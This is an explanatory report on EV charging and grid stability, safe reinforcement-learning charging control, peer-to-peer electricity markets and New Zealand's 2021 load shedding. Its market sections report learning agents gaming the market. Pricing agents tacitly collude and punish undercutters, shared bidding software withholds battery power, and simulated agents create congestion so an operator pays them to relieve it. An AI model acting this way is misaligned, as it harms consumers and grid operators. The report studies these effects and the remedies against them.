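- At 10 seconds, the grid became unstable.

The last result contradicts the simplified model, which had suggested that no delay could cause instability at that share. Zecchino and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the delay below half the calculated limit and the cars' share below half of the total response. For Bornholm the calculated limit was 8 seconds, so the cars should respond within 4 seconds. The locally controlled chargers only just meet this, and the remotely controlled ones don't.

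### How much delay can a continent absorb?

Continental Europe's grid has far more inertia than Bornholm's, but this inertia shrinks as wind and solar replace conventional turbines. *Simulation-Based Assessment of Excessive Frequency Support Behavior of Electric Vehicles*, by Popova, Bose and colleagues from the Technical University of Munich and TenneT's German company, simulated the whole grid with one node per country. The cars' response was added to the reserve that operators already buy. The table gives the recommended limits. A higher percentage means a stronger response here, whereas a higher droop percentage in the Bornholm study means a weaker one.

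| Simulated grid | Stored energy, GW·s | Strongest recommended response | Longest recommended delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1,759 | 5% | 3 s |
| 2050, 62% wind and solar | 674 | 5% | 2 s |
| Entirely renewable | 167 | 3% | 0.5 s |

The fully renewable grid would store only about 40% more energy than the minimum NESO keeps in Britain today, although it would serve a much larger area. Its half-second limit appears to have no safety margin, because elsewhere in the same study Popova and colleagues report instability at 0.5 seconds and above. Both response times measured for Bornholm exceed all three limits.

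In the same simulations, when the fully renewable grid suddenly lost 5 GW and the response had no delay, frequency fell to 49.31 Hz with a 3% response but only to 49.65 Hz with a 10% response. The smaller drop could keep a large failure from causing widespread disconnections. With a delay of about one second, however, even a 5% response made this grid unstable after a loss of only 1.5 GW.

Popova and colleagues conclude that the number of cars is not the limiting factor, because the simulated 2050 grid remained stable even when cars made up all demand. But that test assumed that cars respond without delay. With a delay, each additional car strengthens the total response and shortens the delay the grid can tolerate, so a setting that is safe for a small fleet may be unsafe for a large one. The simulation also treats each country's cars as one block, although real delays vary from car to car,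 which might smooth the response. It does not model local voltage problems.

Fast response from cars is most valuable on grids with little inertia, but these grids also tolerate the least delay. Locally controlled chargers that react well within a second could safely provide a response of moderate strength. Slower fleets need to respond more weakly or provide a different service. Limiting how quickly the fleet changes its power can stop swings from growing, but Zecchino and colleagues warn that a badly tuned limit can let frequency fall further and cause new, slow oscillations. A fleet with a delay of several seconds could still provide a service like Britain's Static Firm Frequency Response, where it switches off a single time after frequency crosses a fixed threshold, as long as its cars don't all switch back on as soon as frequency recovers.

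## Can a learned controller be made to respect voltage and equipment limits?

A transformer's rating affects a learned policy's actions only if engineers build the rating into the training or check the actions against it. Methods differ mainly in what they guarantee. Some make limit violations rare on average, while others are meant to prevent them at every step but can do so only while the controller's data about the network are correct.

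### Limits on average and limits at every step

Let $h_t$ be the load on a transformer at step $t$ minus its rating, so that a positive value means an overload. Su, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, distinguish instantaneous limits from cumulative ones. For the transformer, these are

$$h_t \le 0 \ \text{ for every } t \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \max(h_t, 0)\right] \le \varepsilon$$

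where $\varepsilon$ is the total overload that the designer allows on average.

An average limit of 1 kWh of overload a day permits 100 kWh in one day if the other 99 days have none. It also treats an overload of 120 kW for five minutes the same as one of 10 kW for an hour. This may be acceptable for transformers, since they heat up slowly. Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues note that loading guides permit short, moderate overloads, though their simulation of 600 charging ports doesn't model transformer temperature or ageing. Average limits suit voltage less well, because equipment can switch off as soon as voltage leaves its permitted range. According to Su and colleagues, most limits in power systems must hold at every instant.

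| Method | When it acts | What it offers | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty in the reward | Training | Fewer violations | A well-chosen penalty |
| Lagrange multiplier | Training | Average violations near a chosen level | Operation that resembles training |
| Projection | Every decision | The limit kept at every step | Correct network data, and a permitted action that exists |
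| Runtime shield | Every decision | A veto on actions that it predicts to be unsafe | A correct prediction and a safe substitute |
| Network model in training | Training | Faster learning and fewer violations | A network that matches the model |

### Putting a price on violations

Under a fixed penalty on overload, as with the penalty on missing energy in the earlier one-car example, the policy still breaks the limit whenever doing so earns more than the penalty. If the reward deducts 50p for each kWh of overload, overloading the transformer is profitable on a night when negative prices pay 60p for each extra kWh. A much larger penalty can leave drivers with less energy for no benefit, as in the single-transformer test.

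The self-adjusting penalties of the 600-port policy are an example of constrained optimisation with Lagrange multipliers. With a single multiplier, this method solves

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \max_{\theta}\ \left[J_R(\theta) - \lambda\left(J_C(\theta) - \varepsilon\right)\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, $J_R$ for its expected reward, $J_C$ for its expected total violation and $\lambda$ for the multiplier. The algorithm improves the policy under the current $\lambda$, measures the violations $\hat{C}$ and then updates the multiplier:

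$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda + \eta(\hat{C} - \varepsilon)\right)$$

Suppose the limit is 1 kWh of overload a day, the step size $\eta$ is 2 and the multiplier is 10. If the policy causes 4 kWh of overload, the multiplier rises to 16. If the next version causes only 0.5 kWh, it falls to 15.

The multiplier has no effect once training ends. The finished policy should stay near the average limit on days like those it was trained on, but nothing stops a single bad action. Su and colleagues add that policies trained this way can oscillate around the limit.

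Setting $\varepsilon$ to zero would make the average limit strict if the policy met it exactly, because overload can't be negative and so averages zero only if it never occurs. Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues set this target, but they say a learned policy meets it only approximately, with no guarantee for any given interval. They train against a slightly reduced transformer rating, which leaves a margin for small errors. With a zero target, the update rule above can never lower the multiplier and keeps raising it if some overload is unavoidable.

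Huang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Decentralized Operation of EV Virtual Power Plant with Limited Network Visibility*, used a multiplier in a setting where each controller has little data about the network. They simulated four charging stations with ten chargers each on a standard test network with 33 buses (the points where lines meet and loads connect). Each station had its own policy, which received voltages and loads only from the station's own bus and the buses directly connected to it. The aim was to keep voltage between 0.95 and 1.05 times its nominal value.

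The average violation was 0.0042 of nominal voltage, compared with 0.0061 for the best of three other reinforcement-learning methods. Daily energy cost was $133.5 compared with $140.6, and the average car left 0.58 kWh short instead of 0.76 kWh. The paper reports a cut in violations of about 45%, which fits the comparison with the second-best method, but the cut is 31% against the best one. Some violations remained, and it is unclear how many of them charging caused, because the comparison includes neither a simple charging rule nor a run without charging.

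Huang and colleagues apply one multiplier to a weighted sum of voltage violations and missing energy, so a policy could satisfy the combined limit by serving drivers better while voltage violations get worse. Separate multipliers, like the two that Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues use for overload and driver satisfaction, avoid this problem.

### Correcting each action

Projection lets the policy propose any action and then replaces it with the closest permitted one. Suppose ten cars ask for 7 kW each, 70 kW in total, but their transformer has only 45 kW to spare. The correction solves

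$$\min_{p_1,\dots,p_{10}}\ \sum_{i=1}^{10}(p_i - 7)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{10}p_i \le 45, \quad p_i \ge 0$$

Together, the cars have to give up 25 kW. Because the changes are squared, their total is smallest when every car gives up 2.5 kW and charges at 4.5 kW. The sum of squared changes is then 62.5. Switching three cars off and cutting a fourth by 4 kW would also free 25 kW, but the sum would be 163.

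When requests differ, the same calculation subtracts an equal number of kilowatts from each car, stopping at zero, so small requests can lose a larger share. If five cars ask for 7 kW and five for 2 kW, with 30 kW available, the first group gets 5.5 kW each and the second only 0.5 kW. The transformer limit restricts only the total, so the designer has to decide which cars to cut, and can protect urgent ones by giving their cuts more weight. If one of the original ten cars is about to leave and keeps its full 7 kW, the other nine get about 4.2 kW each.

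Voltage is harder to correct because the voltage at each bus depends nonlinearly on the power drawn at many others. Su and colleagues describe a "safety layer" that uses a linear approximation to keep the calculation fast. Its simplest form also assumes that an action breaks at most one limit at a time, which is unlikely to hold on a badly overloaded street.

### How wrong data defeat the correction

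The 45 kW of spare capacity is an estimate. Suppose the transformer is rated at 200 kW and the controller assumes that the houses are using 155 kW. If they are actually using 170 kW, the corrected plan loads the transformer to 215 kW, even though the projection solved its equation exactly. Two 7 kW chargers run by another aggregator would account for nearly all of the difference. Live metering at the transformer would reveal the error, but the controller could only react at its next step.

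A wrong network model causes the same trouble with voltage. Ignoring reactive power, a balanced load $P$ at the end of a three-phase cable with resistance $R$ lowers the voltage by a fraction of roughly

$$\frac{\Delta V}{V} \approx \frac{RP}{V^2}$$

If $V$ is 400 volts and the controller's records put the resistance at 0.1 ohms, 45 kW of charging causes a voltage drop of 2.8%. If other loads have already brought the voltage down to 0.98 of nominal, it falls to 0.952, just above a limit of 0.95. But if the true resistance is more than 6.7% above the recorded figure, the same charging takes the voltage below the limit.

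Errors of this size are plausible. *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids* (2026) attributes them to poor documentation, ageing equipment and imperfect knowledge of the lines, and models them as normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5%. Under that assumption, about one cable in eleven would have enough extra resistance to break the limit in this example.

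The usual safeguard is to hold some capacity in reserve. If errors in the estimated household load are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 kW, the controller must reserve about 23 kW to keep overloads to one step in a hundred. That leaves 22 kW for the ten cars, or 2.2 kW each. Better measurement would let the controller reserve less and charge the cars faster. Su and colleagues recommend such margins, along with external checks and a fallback, even for methods that in theory never exceed a limit.

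Projection cannot keep the system within its limits if every available action breaks one. If the houses alone use more than 200 kW, the transformer is overloaded even when all charging stops. Only reducing other loads, or feeding power back from cars that can supply it, could bring the transformer within its rating.

### Vetoing unsafe actions

A runtime shield checks the policy's proposed action and substitutes another if it predicts a violation. If that substitute is to stop all charging, the ten cars receive no power even though 45 kW was available.

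*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tested shields on simulated transmission grids, where the policy could disconnect lines to redirect power. The shield simulated each action one step ahead, and if it predicted that any line would exceed 98% of its rating, it blocked the action and left the grid unchanged. The table gives averages from 20 runs on a small grid in which one line had failed.

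| | Steps survived, out of 200 | Highest line loading | Vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Policy with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level policy with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The shield helped the policy last longer but did not keep the lines within their ratings, probably because power from the failed line had already shifted onto the others. The shield could only replace a harmful action with no action, which doesn't relieve an existing overload. The two-level policy, whose upper level chose broader goals for the grid's layout, proposed better actions, and the shield rarely had to block them.

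This is weak evidence for shields. In a test on a larger grid, the policy without a shield also completed all 200 steps, with a peak loading of 88%. The paper is a single-author preprint that still contains an instruction to insert the missing figures, and it reports the number of test runs inconsistently.

A guard that corrects unsafe actions can also make it hard to tell whether the policy itself has learned to act safely. In *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026), people corrected unsafe actions during training, which reduced voltage violations. The paper cautions that these results include the corrected actions, so they don't show that the policy would be safe alone. The same caution applies to any policy trained behind a projection or shield. If the guard later fails, the policy may propose actions whose consequences were never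 part of its training.

### Building the network into training

An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm learns by trial and error how charging affects voltage. In *Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale EV Smart Charging*, Orfanoudakis, Oliehoek and colleagues (2025) instead put the equations for power flow and battery charge into the training. The algorithm can then calculate how a small change in each charger's power would affect voltages and later rewards, and adjust the policy directly. Prices, household loads and car arrivals come from stored examples. In tests, the algorithm reached a stable policy about four times faster with the equations than without them.

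The main test used a network with 34 buses and 150 two-way chargers over 300 steps of 15 minutes. The researchers deliberately overloaded the network, so voltages could leave the permitted range even when no car was charging.

| Controller | Steps with a voltage violation | Average driver satisfaction | Charging cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charging | 24.5 | 52.1% | €0 |
| Full speed on arrival | 36.5 | 100% | €2,545 |
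| Learning without the equations | 30.0 | 90.2% | €1,900 |
| Learning with the equations | 25.3 | 95.6% | €2,025 |
| Planning with perfect foresight | 24.3 | 99.9% | €1,640 |

Compared with no charging, the physics-informed policy added about one step with a violation, while a policy learned without the physics equations added more than five and charging at full speed added twelve. The physics-informed policy's violations were about 15% smaller in total than those without charging, because cars could feed power back when voltage was low. But even perfect foresight barely reduced the number of steps with a violation, so the cars alone could not have kept this network within its limits.

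The paper's results table shows that the new policy cost about 7% more than learning without the equations, not the 19% less stated in its text. It cost more partly because it delivered more energy. Per kWh that stayed in the cars, it cost about 7% less.

The policy also caused fewer violations than ordinary learning when the researchers changed the network's load without retraining it. On a second network, with 123 buses and 500 chargers, it matched or slightly beat the perfect-foresight planner on violations. But the network's electrical data stayed fixed and correct in these tests, so they don't show what would happen if the data were wrong. The equations are used only during training, so nothing checks the finished policy's actions. The policy also needs live data on the load at every bus, and each car's battery level and departure time, which is far more than Huang and colleagues' stations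 received.

### Solving the equations at every decision

*Hierarchical Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Boundary for Spatio-Temporal Vehicle-to-Grid Scheduling* describes a controller that solves the power-flow equations as part of each decision. An upper-level policy sets each station's total charging and some generator outputs and voltages. A numerical solver then finds the remaining voltages needed to balance supply and demand, and a projection corrects any violations of other limits. A lower level divides each station's power among its cars. The study compared this design with model predictive control (MPC) on three simulated grids.

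| Grid | Cost compared with MPC | Largest power-balance error | Computing time | Computing time for MPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | 10% higher | 0.0020 | 1.0 s | 309 s |
| 30 buses | 13% higher | 0.0002 | 0.9 s | 473 s |
| 141 buses | 7% higher | 0.41 | 5.0 s | 5,173 s |

These times imply that the policy was roughly 300 to 1,000 times faster than MPC, although the paper's text gives speed-ups of only 52 to 319 times. The power-balance error on the largest grid is a more serious problem and is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim of near-zero violations. Power on a real grid always balances, so a plan that doesn't balance would produce different flows and voltages from the ones the controller checked. The other learned policies had much larger errors on this grid, from 164 to 1,706.

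Cost comparisons also need care. In their tests on the 14-bus grid, constrained policy optimisation cost 39% less than MPC, but its plans didn't balance and it gave only 69% of cars the charge they needed. Su and colleagues group this method with those they consider able to enforce strict limits. However, it applies its limits to the policy during training, whereas the projection for the ten cars corrects each action. The label "constrained" is therefore a poor guide to how a controller will behave in operation.

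To protect drivers, the hierarchical controller calculates the least power that each car needs now if it is still to finish on time. With hourly steps, this is

$$P_t^{\min} = \max\left(0,\ E_t - n\,P_{\max}\right)$$

where $E_t$ is the energy still missing in kWh, $P_{\max}$ the charger's rating in kW and $n$ the number of hours left after the current one. For a car that needs 14 kWh from a 7 kW charger, the minimum is zero until two hours before departure, and then 7 kW. Every car in the tests received its required charge.

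This rule depends on knowing the departure time, and it applies to each car separately. Suppose the ten cars behind the 45 kW limit all need 14 kWh and leave at the same time. If the controller waits until two hours before departure, the rule requires 70 kW. The transformer can then deliver only 90 of the 140 kWh needed, so the average car leaves 5 kWh short. To serve all ten, the controller has to start charging more than three hours before departure, even though waiting longer would not immediately break the limit. This conflict was unlikely in the study because one car arrived at each station every hour and stayed for eight hours, which spread out the deadlines.

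### When does learning beat a simple rule?

*Reinforcement Learning for Vehicle-to-Grid Voltage Regulation* (Wang, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct comparison between a learned policy and droop control, a standard rule. It simulates hubs of two-way chargers on a 34-bus network. Under droop control, each hub measures its own voltage, so the hubs don't need to communicate. A hub does nothing while its voltage is within 2% of the nominal value. Below that range, it feeds in more power the further the voltage falls, reaching its maximum at 90% of nominal.

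| Hours in a day with average voltage below 0.95 | No control | Learned policy | Droop rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hub, mild overload, unlimited battery energy | 13 | 6 | 6 |
| One hub, mild overload, realistic batteries | 13 | 12 | 11 |
| Five hubs, mild overload | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Five hubs, severe overload | 17 | 15 | 2 |

With one hub and realistic batteries, the number of available cars and their charge mattered much more than the choice of controller. With five hubs and a mild overload, both controllers brought the average voltage back into range. Under severe overload, the simple rule worked far better because it pushed the hubs towards their maximum output.

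The policy had enough power available, since the droop rule used the same hubs. The test load was also within the range used in training: it peaked at three times the normal level, and training had included loads of up to four times. Wang and colleagues describe the policy's voltage recovery as within 10% of the droop rule's, but the whole permitted range is only 10% wide. They also credit the policy with preserving the cars' charge, but its reward included only voltage, and the five-hub test assumed that enough battery capacity was always available. The study doesn't report costs, so it can't show whether the policy used the batteries more cheaply. It also averages voltage across all buses, so a single bus could be out of range during an hour counted as safe.

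A fixed rule is hard to beat when heavy load causes low voltage, because the right response is simple and each hub can work it out from its own measurement. Learning has more to offer when cars compete for limited capacity and the best choice depends on which drivers will leave soon or how prices will change. The gains over Round-Robin in the 600-port simulation suggest this, but Round-Robin ignores transformer limits. A stronger baseline would be Round-Robin followed by a projection onto each transformer's spare capacity. Similarly, Orfanoudakis and colleagues included only one simple charging rule in their comparison, charging at full speed, and the hierarchical study compared its policy only with MPC and other learned policies.

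Until such comparisons exist, the safer design is to enforce the limit with a simple rule or projection and let the learned policy decide which cars charge within it. If the network data are right, a poor decision by the policy then leaves drivers with higher bills or less charge, but doesn't overload the transformer.

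## What can go wrong when households trade electricity through learning agents?

In a peer-to-peer market, each household has a software agent that buys and sells electricity for it, usually to lower the household's bill. Nobody has to plan the street's total consumption. Real-world trials have been small, and most evidence on agents that learn how to bid comes from simulations.

### One trade, step by step

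Many designs use a double auction, in which buyers and sellers both name prices. The software sorts the bids from high to low and the sellers' asks from low to high, then matches them until the next buyer offers less than the next seller wants. Some markets give every matched pair the same price. Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub (2026), in *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets*, use

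$$P^* = k\,p_b + (1-k)\,p_s$$

where $p_b$ is the lowest accepted bid, $p_s$ the highest accepted ask and $k$ a number between 0 and 1. Other markets price each pair separately. Households then buy whatever they still need from an ordinary supplier at the retail price, and sell any leftover solar power to the grid at a lower feed-in tariff. A local trade benefits both sides only if its price lies between the two.

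*Empirical case study of a digitally enabled energy community with prosumers* reports on a trial with 11 households in Landau, Germany, with a feed-in tariff of 11.0 cents per kWh and a retail price of 23.7 cents. In a hypothetical quarter-hour, one house has 0.5 kWh of spare solar electricity and asks for 14 cents per kWh, while a neighbour needs 0.8 kWh and bids 20 cents. They trade 0.5 kWh at the midpoint, 17 cents, and the supplier covers the other 0.3 kWh.

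| | Without the trade | With the trade |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's income | 5.5 cents | 8.5 cents |
| Buyer's cost | 19.0 cents | 15.6 cents |

This assumes that no network charges apply to the local trade. In Landau, local electricity was exempt from network charges and some levies, which saved 13.31 cents per kWh, more than the 12.7-cent gap between the feed-in and retail prices. With those charges and levies added, even electricity sold at 11.0 cents would cost the buyer 24.3 cents, so the neighbours would have no reason to trade.

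### What happened in Walenstadt

The Quartierstrom ("district power") market ran for a year in the Swiss town of Walenstadt, ending in January 2020. It included 37 households below one substation (Ableitner, Meeuw and colleagues, 2019, *Quartierstrom*). Of these, 27 had solar panels, with a combined peak output of 280 kW, and the community had 80 kWh of battery storage. The organisers had contacted 41 households (Tiefenbeck, 2019), so nearly all of them joined.

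Residents set their price limits in a web app. A small computer in each smart meter combined those limits with the measured consumption or surplus and submitted the bids. Every 15 minutes, an auction matched the bids and priced each trade halfway between bid and ask. The local utility bought and sold the remainder at its existing tariffs. The computers ran the auction jointly on a blockchain, a shared record that needs no central operator. Ableitner and colleagues describe no reinforcement learning in the bidding software.

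Trades also carried a reduced network charge, because the electricity didn't pass through the higher levels of the grid. Swiss law didn't provide for such a discount, so the research budget paid for it. The trial therefore doesn't show whether the market would have been worthwhile at normal charges.

In March 2019, according to Tiefenbeck, the community covered 34.1% of its consumption with local solar power, compared with 19.0% without the system. It used 64.6% of its solar output locally, compared with 36.0%. Both pairs of figures imply the same ratio of production to consumption, so the "without" case is probably a recalculation that counts only what each house used from its own roof. Surplus solar power flows to nearby homes with or without a market, so the figures measure how much neighbours could share and are weak evidence that anyone changed when they used electricity.

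*Bidding on a Peer-to-Peer Energy Market*, a study of a full year of bids, found that residents understood the auction and got better at using it, but didn't pay the premium for local solar power that they had said they would. Ledger Insights reports that the project later replaced individual price limits with automatic pricing because power went unsold when sellers asked too much. The follow-up project also sets prices automatically, according to EM-Power's *Field Test of the First Local Electricity Market Successfully Completed*. The choice of software matters more if residents are happy to let it set prices.

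### Agents that learn to bid

Multi-agent reinforcement learning can also produce bidding policies. In *PowerMarketJax*, Pan, Qin and colleagues (2026) simulated this for 1,200 households, using data from Belgian homes with solar panels. Each agent had access to its own battery level, its electricity surplus or shortage, and the public retail and export prices, but not to other households' bids. The agents didn't communicate, and each learned to maximise its own profit.

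The average household's net cost was €1.20 a day with agents that bid truthfully and between €0.69 and €0.77 with the best learning agents. Part of this saving may not last, because the policy with the highest average profit sold the energy initially stored in the batteries and left them nearly empty. A household can't repeat that without recharging its battery.

A more ordinary strategy is to charge around midday, when solar power is cheap, and discharge in the evening. Pan and colleagues tested this with a fixed schedule. A single household following the schedule gained about €1.13 a day, but the gain shrank as others adopted it and became a loss at around 210 to 240 households, just under a fifth of the community. Their charging raised the midday price and their discharging lowered the evening price until the difference no longer covered energy losses and battery wear.

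The profitable outcome therefore requires some households to use the schedule and others not to. Agents with separate policies managed this in the comparison reported for one of the two algorithms, whereas none of the agents that shared one policy took the opportunity. A company that installs the same policy in every home could have the same problem.

### A valid trade can overload a cable

An auction can balance purchases and sales exactly and still overload the network, because the trades don't determine which cables the power flows through. Suppose ten homes at the far end of a street share a cable that can carry 60 kW. At noon their solar panels send 50 kW towards the transformer. Two of the homes then sell 7 kW each from their batteries to buyers near the transformer. The trades balance, but the cable now carries 64 kW, which is 4 kW over its limit.

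If those 14 kW went to cars charging at the far end, the flow on the shared cable would stay at 50 kW. An auction based only on price and quantity treats the two trades the same, and so does a network discount for trading below the same substation, like the one in Walenstadt.

The danger comes from trades that change what devices do. In Walenstadt, the auction priced energy that meters had already measured, and Ableitner and colleagues mention using the system to limit solar output or demand peaks only as a future possibility. An agent that controls a large battery or a car charger, however, can create a new power flow to get a better price.

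*LLM-Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Expert Workflow for Real-Time P2P Energy Trading* (2025) warns that market outcomes become infeasible if they ignore physical limits. In its simulations, the agents' environment includes the flow of power through the network, and the distribution operator coordinates the local price. The agents therefore learn from the network, but their actions still need to be checked against physical limits, for the reasons given in the previous section.

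### A market that changes while agents learn

As with chargers that all learn to use the same cheap hour, an agent's best bid depends on neighbours that are also learning. If agent $i$ takes action $a_i$ and the others take actions $a_{-i}$, its expected profit is

$$\bar r_i(a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i})\, r_i(a_i,a_{-i})$$

where $\pi_{-i}(a_{-i})$ is the probability that the others act in that way, and $r_i$ the resulting profit. Each time the others update their policies, $\pi_{-i}$ changes, and estimates based on earlier rounds become out of date.

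The battery schedule shows how this could prevent training from settling. With 150 households using it, a newcomer would still profit. If 150 more learned this from the same past prices and all adopted the schedule at the same time, all 300 would lose money. If most of them then gave it up, the schedule would be profitable again. Pan and colleagues don't report such a cycle, but their results contain the conditions for one.

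Lotfi and colleagues simulated a local electricity market with ten buyers and ten sellers, a feed-in tariff of 10 cents and a retail price of 20 cents. Each agent was a large language model prompted with its last ten bids and rewards. Over 100 rounds, the local price rose from about 14 to 18 cents without settling. At 18 cents, sellers received 80% of the gain from each trade, whereas the theoretical equilibrium price of 15 cents would have split it equally. Lotfi and colleagues attribute the rise to sellers inferring that buyers would accept a slightly higher price each time, since even an expensive local trade was cheaper than buying from the grid.

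A simpler learner, which usually repeated its most successful price and occasionally tried another, settled at about 16.5 cents after some 40 rounds. When the researchers raised both tariffs by 7 cents without retraining it, it did worse than random bidding because its learned price was now below the feed-in tariff. The language model did well, but its prompt included the tariffs, so the comparison was unfair. A simple learner would have adjusted automatically if it had chosen a position between the feed-in and retail prices, such as 65% of the way up, instead of a fixed price.

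### Keeping prices high without an agreement

Tacit collusion means that competitors keep prices high without an explicit agreement. The best-known result on tacit collusion by algorithms comes from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), which simulated firms that repeatedly set prices using Q-learning, the method introduced earlier for the single car. The algorithms consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, although they could not communicate. If one cut its price, the others punished it with low prices for a while, then gradually returned to the high price.

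Punishment can sustain a high price. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 cents a round at that price. The first could earn 15 cents in one round by undercutting the second, but if the second responded with three rounds of low prices, the first would earn only 6 cents in each. It would gain 5 cents and then lose 12. An agent would therefore keep its price high if it values future profit, but undercut if it considers only the current round.

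Calvano and colleagues found the same behaviour when they varied costs, demand and the number of firms. *By Fair Means or Foul* (2024) reports that newer neural-network algorithms can also reach prices above the competitive level without being instructed to. Both results come from simulated markets. The main objection to applying them more widely is that high prices have other causes. A seller may be the only one able to serve a location, or an algorithm may not have explored lower prices enough.

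Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, tried to separate these causes in a simulated market with four power generators. They trained agents in 18 versions of the market and selected three suspicious cases for closer tests:

- They forced one agent to compete aggressively and checked whether the others punished it.
- They removed most of the agents' memory and concern for future profit, then repeated the test.
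- They let the generators keep choosing their best immediate response, to see whether an initial gain led to lower profits later.

Two cases fitted tacit collusion on all three tests. The third had high prices but no punishment, so Seredyński and Tsaousoglou attribute it to ordinary market power. Even in the first two, bids stayed high after the agents had lost their memory and foresight, which suggests that grid congestion explained part of the price. During training, the software that evaluated each agent's actions could also use joint market information, which real competitors would not normally share. The results are therefore weaker evidence about companies that train their agents separately.

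Learning agents can also fail to find a profitable way to cooperate. In Pan and colleagues' simulated market for reserve power, if all generators had raised their reserve bids to £150 per MWh, they could have earned £9.05 million more a day than under truthful bidding. The learning agents gained only £0.56–3.69 million, because a generator that raised its bid alone gained almost nothing. Market operators therefore can't assume that prices will be collusive just because bidders use learning agents.

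The evidence from a real electricity market concerns large batteries in Australia, many of which use bidding software from the same few providers. Eschenbaum (2026), in *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, recalculated market results to see what each battery would have earned by offering more power. He then tested whether its bids fitted the aim of maximising

$$\Pi_i + \lambda \sum_j \Pi_j$$

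where $\Pi_i$ is the profit of the battery's owner and the sum covers rival-owned batteries that use the same software. Suppose that offering more power would earn the owner $100 but cost those rivals $150 by lowering the price. An owner acting alone ($\lambda=0$) would offer it, while software that gave the rivals' profits full weight ($\lambda=1$) would withhold it.

Eschenbaum's estimate of $\lambda$ was close to 1 in the evening peak, but only where one provider's software controlled more than about 30% of the battery capacity near the market price. He estimates the cost to consumers at about $5.5 million a year. As a check, he formed 500 artificial groups of batteries with different software, and none explained the bids as well as the real groups did.

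This single-author working paper infers the software's behaviour from bids. It doesn't show whether the software learned to withhold power by trial and error or did so for some other reason. It doesn't cover households either, but it identifies a plausible risk for them. One company could supply the agents for most homes in a neighbourhood, and those homes might then bid like one large seller even though they have separate owners.

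### Which remedies address which problem?

Network charges can make the price of a trade reflect the wires it uses. A flat discount for local trades, as in Landau and Walenstadt, mainly encourages trading, while a charge that rises when a cable is crowded discourages trades that would add to the strain. The Reiner Lemoine Institut's *Project Report “BEST”* describes a German trading system with charges that vary by time and place. The institute says field tests confirmed the system's potential but also identified requirements for metering and common technical standards. As with other price signals, the operator has to guess how strongly agents will react.

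Operator approval is more direct. After each auction, the distribution operator would add the proposed trades to all other expected flows and reject or reduce those that exceed a limit. On the 60 kW cable, it would cut the two battery sales from 14 to 10 kW. The operator needs good data on the network, including homes that don't take part in the market. Blocking trades can also reduce competition, because a buyer cut off from distant sellers may have only one or two left. In Seredyński and Tsaousoglou's simulations, prices rose much further above the competitive level when grid limits applied.

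Compensating households for blocked trades would create another problem. In a different simulated market, Pan and colleagues let an operator pay battery companies to relieve congestion. The learning agents planned extra charging on the crowded line, which increased the relief the operator had to buy. With 24 companies, the operator bought relief in 18.7% of periods, up from 5.0%. Walsh had warned that aggregators could plan a peak and then be paid to remove it, and the agents did this without being programmed to. A monitor that excluded the extra charging from the calculation largely removed the effect. An operator that pays for relief needs such a check, and one that rejects trades shouldn't pay for energy that a household only claims it would have sold.

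Household markets already have a price cap in effect, because a buyer can always turn to the supplier. In the Landau example, collusion could take away the buyer's saving but could not push the price above the supplier's 23.7 cents. A lower cap of 20 cents would guarantee the buyer a saving of at least 3.7 cents per kWh, but it would also weaken the incentive to keep battery power for the evening, and it wouldn't stop agents from withholding energy. Automatic pricing goes further by preventing agents from setting the price directly, although they could still influence it by choosing when to charge and discharge.

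Market monitors would need to know which company's software submits each bid, because ownership records alone would make homes with the same agent look like independent competitors. High prices would be a reason to investigate, for instance by checking whether other agents punish one that starts to undercut them. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou could force an agent to undercut the others because they controlled the simulation. In a real market, a monitor would need the software company's cooperation or a copy of the agent's policy to test.

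## What happens when the software fails or is attacked?

On the evening of 9 August 2021, one of the coldest of the year, New Zealand's electricity demand reached a record 7,157 MW and more than 34,000 households lost power. *Investigation into electricity supply interruptions of 9 August 2021* (2021), which the energy minister commissioned from the business ministry, MBIE, found that no household needed to lose anything except its hot water. Enough flexible load to cover the shortfall went unused, while a faulty program sent some local networks instructions to make unnecessary cuts.

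### How a faulty program cut off homes

New Zealand's distribution operators have long used ripple control, a signal sent through the power lines, to switch off hot water cylinders temporarily. Some had already done so that afternoon, after the system operator, Transpower, warned that supply would be tight. Shortly after 18:00, weed blocked the water intakes of a hydro station, cutting its output by about 124 MW. Wind farm output was also falling.

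At 18:47 Transpower told every network to cut demand by 1%, or about 71 MW in total. Demand fell by that much within six minutes, and by 19:08 it was down about 3%. A minute later, Transpower nevertheless sent 33 networks and large industrial customers individual limits, which it had calculated with its "load shed and restore" tool. This was conventional software that shared out demand according to annual consumption, without any machine learning. Some of the limits made no sense, as the Electricity Authority's *Immediate assurance review of the 9 August 2021 demand management event* (2021), the regulator's first report, shows:

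| Network | Actual load, MW | Limit from the tool, MW | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unison | 298 | 192 | −36% |
| Wellington Electricity | 551 | 430 | −22% |
| Northpower | 165 | 207.7 | +26% |

Northpower could not have used more than 190 MW. An aluminium smelter received a limit close to twice its usual consumption.

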